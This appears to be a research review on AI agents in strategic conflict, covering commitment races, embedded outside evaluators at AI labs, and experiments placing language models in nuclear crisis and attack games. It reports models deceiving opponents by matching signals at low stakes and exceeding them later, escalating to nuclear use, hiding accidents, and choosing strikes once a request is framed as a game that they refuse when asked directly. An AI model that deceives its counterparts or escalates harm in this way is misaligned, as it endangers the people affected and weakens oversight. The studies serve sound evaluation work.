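Perfect transparency would not guarantee cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game remains an equilibrium at any level of transparency, because the players can submit programs that ignore each other. Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore read each other's code and still both defect. However, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) argues that players who understand each other well enough to reach a Nash equilibrium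 could often use the same understanding to reveal cooperative commitments.

### Racing to commit

Agents that can bind themselves may also use this ability to make threats. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, and each can commit to attacking unless the other gives up the prize. If only one commits, it gets the prize and the other gets nothing. If neither commits, they share the prize equally. If both commit, they attack each other and each loses 100. This is a game of chicken, and each agent has a reason to commit before the other does.

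A collision can happen if A commits without knowing that B already has. If A thinks B won't commit later, A should commit when the chance that B has already committed is below one-third. If A thinks B is about to commit anyway, waiting is worth nothing, and A should accept a chance of up to one-half for fear of being second.

Transparency can reduce this danger by letting A see B's commitment immediately and give way instead of making an incompatible threat. It might also reveal B's preparations early enough for the two to negotiate. But a threat wins concessions only if the other side knows about it, so transparency also rewards whoever commits first. The risk of a collision may be greatest when agents expect others to see their commitments soon, but not immediately.

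An agent that commits first may lose the advantage of doing so if its rival cannot observe the commitment perfectly. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the first mover's advantage. If the second mover is already sure what the first will do, it dismisses any sign to the contrary as an error, so the first mover cannot influence it by doing something else. An agent might still commit if it wrongly expected this to influence its rival.

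Agents could also make more careful commitments. If they chose independently in the game above, each would commit one-third of the time in the mixed equilibrium, so both threats would be carried out 11 per cent of the time and each agent's expected payoff would be about 33. In the Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the agenda, an agent instead commits to attack only if its rival refuses a particular split. Both agents would be better off with any split that gives each more than 33. But if A insists on 60 and B on 50, both will still attack. The agenda therefore suggests committing to a bargaining procedure, such as alternating offers, instead of a single split.

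It also proposes "surrogate goals" to make failed threats less harmful. B's agent might commit to respond to threats against a worthless test cluster as if they were threats against its main project. If the test cluster were slightly easier to threaten, A would target it instead, and carrying out the threat would do B little harm. This would help B only if A believed the commitment and B did not attract many more threats than before.

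### Outside evaluators and the US–China channel

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development.

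The pledges were easy to make, so they were weak evidence of either company's intentions. Letting evaluators publish what they find is a better signal, because a careless developer has more to lose from it. Suppose a developer would lose 100 from a damaging report and gain 30 from winning public trust. If evaluators have a 5 per cent chance of finding something damaging at a careful developer and a 60 per cent chance at a careless one, only the careful developer can expect to gain by letting them in. If developers could suppress two-thirds of damaging findings, the careless one would let them in too.

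Anthropic has begun to carry out its pledge. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has begun receiving employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with Accenture, whose independence is more doubtful. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

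OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a problem completely.

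Employees must also feel free to talk to evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

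The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in the same month as the pledges. Agreeing to talk demands little of either government, so the channel reveals little about their intentions. Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but they think regular contact can help states negotiate more demanding commitments and notice when the other side's aims change.

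The channel could be most useful after an AI agent carries out an intrusion that nobody ordered. The responsible government's claim that the intrusion was an accident would be more convincing if outside evaluators had examined the agent's logs and could confirm the claim.

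## How language models behave in escalation games

The players in the formal models above weigh their payoffs and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. AI agents built on language models may not do either reliably, so researchers have put language models into simulated crises to see what they choose. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight countries in a simulation and found that several of the models tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models in that comparison were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

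### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne wanted longer contests, in which players could build reputations. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

There were seven scenarios, including a race for minerals, a test of an alliance and a feared first strike. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at the deadline won. Each turn had four steps:

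1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intention, called the signal, and separately chose an action, which did not have to match.
4. Both actions took effect at once, and the side that had escalated further gained territory.

The models chose from 30 actions. They saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne scored each action on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A single tactical strike on a military target scored 450, and a threat to destroy major cities scored 850. For each model, the next table gives the share of games in which it reached these levels.

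| Model | Tactical use or higher (450+) | Threat against cities or higher (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical nuclear level in 95 per cent of games. This figure may overstate nuclear use, because a threat against cities also scores above the 450 threshold for that level. Payne counts three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

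Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks were accidents. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one, and GPT-5.2 had chosen actions scoring 950 and 725. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, objects that the game tied aggression to winning. A model automatically lost ground if it conceded. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces but ended the game only if both sides launched all-out attacks at once. These rules give a player little reason to be Soft. The high rate of nuclear use is therefore weak evidence about what the same models would do if a nuclear exchange left them worse off than yielding.

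The rules cannot explain why one model's behaviour varied so much between games. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one.

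Payne acknowledges that he did not vary deadlines separately from scenarios, so the threat of a coup or a first strike may have caused part of the change. Whatever the cause, a rival that had watched GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have taken it for a Soft player. In two of the games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through, and GPT-5.2 attacked shortly afterward.

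### Signals, threats and credibility

Payne counted a signal as honest if the action came within 50 points of it. By this measure, GPT-5.2 did what it had announced 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. At low levels of conflict, Claude matched its signal for 84 per cent of actions (those scoring below 200), but it went further than announced for 70 per cent of actions scoring between 200 and 500 and 60 per cent of those above 500. Payne thinks Claude deliberately built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later.

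Some of this pattern comes from the scoring. A model could announce a diplomatic protest (3 points), send troops across the border (50 points) and still count as honest, whereas going one step beyond a signalled tactical strike counted as a mismatch. Sorting turns by the action taken also makes severe actions more likely to exceed their signals. But some of the deception seems to have been intentional. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's shorter account of the tournament, quotes a passage in which Claude wrote that its opponent probably expected restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit the mistake.

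Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent step down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of all nuclear-level actions, which include announcements. For actions at the tactical level or above, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another, the latter based on only 28 actions. These figures do not measure deterrence very well, because a threat that keeps an opponent from escalating further still counts as a failure unless the opponent also de-escalates.

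Payne also argues that mutual credibility can speed up escalation. His evidence is the three games in which a model played itself.

| Players | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

In Payne's interpretation, each Claude believed the other's threats and escalated quickly instead of backing down. He describes turn 4 as the start of nuclear use, but it was probably only the first nuclear signal. On turn 5, one Claude wrote that both sides had begun signalling, then chose a series of tactical strikes.

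Three games are too few to support a general conclusion about credibility. Two of the three pairs had high credibility, so if credibility had no effect and each pair was equally likely to play the shortest game, a high-credibility pair would still play it two times in three. The low-credibility pair was the first to take a nuclear-level action, and the GPT-5.2 pair never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The Claude and GPT-5.2 pairs also played different scenarios.

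Payne calls a player "credible" if it does what it says, so a player that promises restraint and keeps its promise is highly credible, even though it poses no credible threat. Payne rates both the two Claudes and the two GPT-5.2s as highly credible, but the Claudes may have resembled a pair of Hard players and the GPT-5.2s a pair of Soft ones. If so, their games should have gone differently.

The accidents provide a better test of private information, because only the player whose action had changed knew the change was accidental. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling the opponent, but none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. A simple denial might not have helped, since no outside evaluator could confirm it.

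### Whether a third player makes conflict more likely

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game and ran it many more times. In each round, every agent chooses whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ends the game. An agent does best by attacking alone, next best if nobody attacks, worse if everyone attacks, and worst if it does nothing while another attacks. The game lasts at most ten rounds, but the agents do not normally know this.

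Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Each model played copies of itself 20 times in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Games with an attack, out of 80 | Attack came in the first round | More than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 52 (65%) | 51 | 27 |
| Three players | 65 (81.3%) | 59 | 51 |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 80 (100%) | 60 | 52 |
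| Two players who can send messages | 34 (42.5%) | 33 | 7 |

The result for games with a known end follows from the same backward reasoning as the chain-store paradox, and several agents wrote out that reasoning. Sonnet, which never attacked in the ordinary two-player games, attacked in every game with a known end.

Chupilkin interprets the three-player result as evidence that a world with several powers is less stable. But adding a third player would make conflict more likely even if no agent became more aggressive. If each agent attacks independently with probability a, the chance of peace is (1 − a)² with two agents and (1 − a)³ with three. If conflict occurs in 65 per cent of two-player games, the chance of peace with three players is 0.35<sup>3/2</sup>, or 21 per cent. The expected rate of conflict is then 79 per cent, very close to the 81.3 per cent observed.

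The four models differ, but this calculation treats them as alike. The next table repeats it for each model, using conflict rates worked out from Chupilkin's figures.

| Model | Two players | Three players, predicted from numbers alone | Three players, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% |
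| Average | 65% | 71% | 81% |

The prediction falls to 71 per cent because adding another agent that never attacks has no effect, and GPT-5 and Gemini were already close to the maximum. The larger number of agents therefore explains only about 6 points of the 16-percentage-point increase in conflict. Most of the rest comes from only six games played by Sonnet.

The number of attackers gives stronger evidence. In two-player games, the same calculation predicts that both agents would attack in about 26 games, and they did so in 27. This suggests that copies of a model did not always make the same choice. In three-player games, it predicts that all three would attack in about 18 games, but they did so in 33. Sonnet can account for at most six of these. The agents were also more aggressive in three-player games, where 62 per cent of them attacked, compared with 49 per cent in two-player games.

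A likely reason is that doing nothing becomes more dangerous with more players. If each opponent attacks half the time, an agent that holds back has a 50 per cent chance of being attacked in a two-player game and a 75 per cent chance in a three-player game. Chupilkin also found that references to precaution and pre-emption rose from 28 to 34 per cent of entries in the agents' written reasoning.

Six of the three-player conflicts began after the first round, but Chupilkin does not report the timing for each model. If these were Sonnet's six conflicts, the third player made an established peace less likely to last and did not prompt Sonnet to attack in the first round.

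The experiment provides little evidence about the other ways a third party can matter, because no agent can protect another, join a fight already under way or offer a settlement that leaves someone out. Agents also cannot retaliate, because the first attack ends the game. The experiment tests the fear of being attacked first, which is closer to AI races in which the only possible response is to race as well.

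### When messages help

Communication seems to have reduced conflict a good deal in Chupilkin's experiment, but it is unclear how. Agents chose an action and wrote a message in the same step, and the other agent could read the message only in later rounds. All but one of the 34 conflicts in games with messages began in the first round, before either agent had read one. First-round attacks fell from 51 games without messages to 33 with them, and this drop cannot be due to agents reading promises of restraint. Agents may have held back because they expected messages to help later, or because the mention of a public channel made the game seem more cooperative.

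Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *GT-HARMBENCH* that messages can also worsen outcomes. They tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios based on AI risks, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons. Each scenario had the structure of one of six standard two-player games. Overall, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61 per cent of the time. The rate was 47 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 77 per cent in chicken, a game that ends in disaster if neither side gives way.

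Exchanging messages improved results on average across the six games. In chicken, however, the share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6 to 26 per cent with messages, and to 38 per cent with binding contracts. After receiving a message that the other player would swerve, models often went straight. That is the best reply to a player who will certainly swerve, but it leads to a crash if both players reason the same way. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides worked much better, raising the share of best outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points.

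These results fit the earlier point about agents that race to commit. Reassurance can help when each side fears an attack, but it may invite a challenge when each side hopes the other will give way.

### How much depends on the prompt

Cobben and colleagues also changed how they presented the games. Adding numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios lowered the share of best outcomes by about 11 percentage points. When they removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and showed only the payoffs, models made the self-interested choice 91 per cent of the time. Neither change should affect a player who cares only about its payoff.

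*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, into a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. Prompts that emphasised coercion made all eight escalate more, while prompts that emphasised norms strongly reduced escalation. Claude Opus 4.7 escalated least. Payne had called the older Claude Sonnet 4 a "calculating hawk" in another game, but the two games differ too much to show that Claude has become more peaceful.

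In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), how often models threatened or used nuclear weapons depended on which country they were advising. Most did so least often for the United States, though Claude, Gemini and GLM did so even less often for Israel. A developer that tested an agent only as an adviser to one country could therefore misjudge how it would behave when advising another.

Presenting a decision as a game can also change whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several of the nine models it tested refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine made a choice when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Results from such games may include choices that a model would refuse to make in a more realistic setting.

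It is also unclear whether models are unusually prone to escalate. In the geopolitical simulations of *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both people and models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Gemini and Claude showed the largest increases, ChatGPT changed relatively little, and people were in the middle of the range. These results are less alarming than the earlier comparison with national security experts, but they come from different models, people and scenarios.

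### What the experiments leave out

None of these three main designs reproduces the choice that B faces when A starts its run. Payne's ladder has both limited and unlimited actions, but the two sides move at the same time, so neither can observe a challenge and then decide how far to go in response. Chupilkin's agents have only one kind of attack. In GT-HarmBench, each player chooses only once.

The designs also do not draw agents' types from known probabilities. Payne describes the leaders' characters but not how much each outcome is worth to them, so if a model fights, an observer cannot tell whether it preferred fighting to yielding or wrongly expected the other side to back down. Chupilkin ranks the outcomes but gives every agent the same ranking, which they all know.

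Nothing real is at stake for the models in these games. Cobben and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and found such signs in only 0.34 per cent of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may not write down everything that influences its choice. Even a model that treats a scenario as real gives only a one-word answer and does not have to operate a weapon or attack a computer system.

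Chupilkin points out that there is no natural population of prompts to sample from, so no experiment can show that a result holds for all prompts. But a researcher can check whether the result holds after a few changes that leave the game the same, such as reordering the options or replacing a war with a commercial dispute.

### A direct test of the two-level game

An experiment could use the payoffs that Kilgour and Zagare published. In the first stage, the experimenters would tell each model the other's preferences, so none of the eight pairings should end in a fight. If models often fought anyway, private information could not be the reason, and there would be little point in testing more complicated predictions.

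In the second stage, a computer would draw each player's type at random, tell both players the odds, and show each player only their own type. If A is 80 per cent likely to be Hard, and B independently has the same chance of being Hard at each level, the theory allows the following outcomes.

| Chance that B is Hard at each level | With a Limited response | Without a Limited response |
|---|---|---|
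| 90% | A does not start | A starts and B concedes |
| 40% | A starts, and Limited conflict follows 40% of the time | A starts and B concedes |

These probabilities are deliberately far from the two-thirds threshold, so a model that makes small numerical errors should still choose correctly. If a Limited response is available, starting the run is worth 46 to A at 90 per cent and 76 at 40 per cent, compared with 60 for staying out.

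The top row is the most informative because removing an option from B should change what A does. But if A started the run in both cases and B always conceded, that would not refute the theory, because the same beliefs also support an equilibrium in which B never responds. The experimenter would need to ask A what it expected B to do after a challenge, and what it expected if A escalated further.

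The same questions could test whether a Limited response works as a signal. When B's types at the two levels are independent, interference should not change A's estimate of the probability that B would strike back. When the types are correlated as in the earlier example, the estimate should rise from 18 to 75 per cent. A model that became equally cautious in both cases would be reacting to the interference itself rather than to what it revealed about B.

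The number of games needed to test a prediction would depend on the prediction. With 100 games, an outcome that occurs 40 per cent of the time can be measured to within about 10 percentage points, but with 20 games the margin would be more than 20 points. In the equilibrium where B is 20 per cent likely to be Hard at each level, all-out conflict happens in only 1 per cent of games, so it would take about 300 games to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

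The experimenter should pair different models as well as copies of the same one, and repeat the games with different stories, languages and orders of options. Some games could also run on a closed computer network where A and B each have a real computing job. B could pause A's job for ten minutes as a Limited response or delete it as an Unlimited one. The stakes would still be small, but the agents would have to carry out their threats instead of choosing them from a list.
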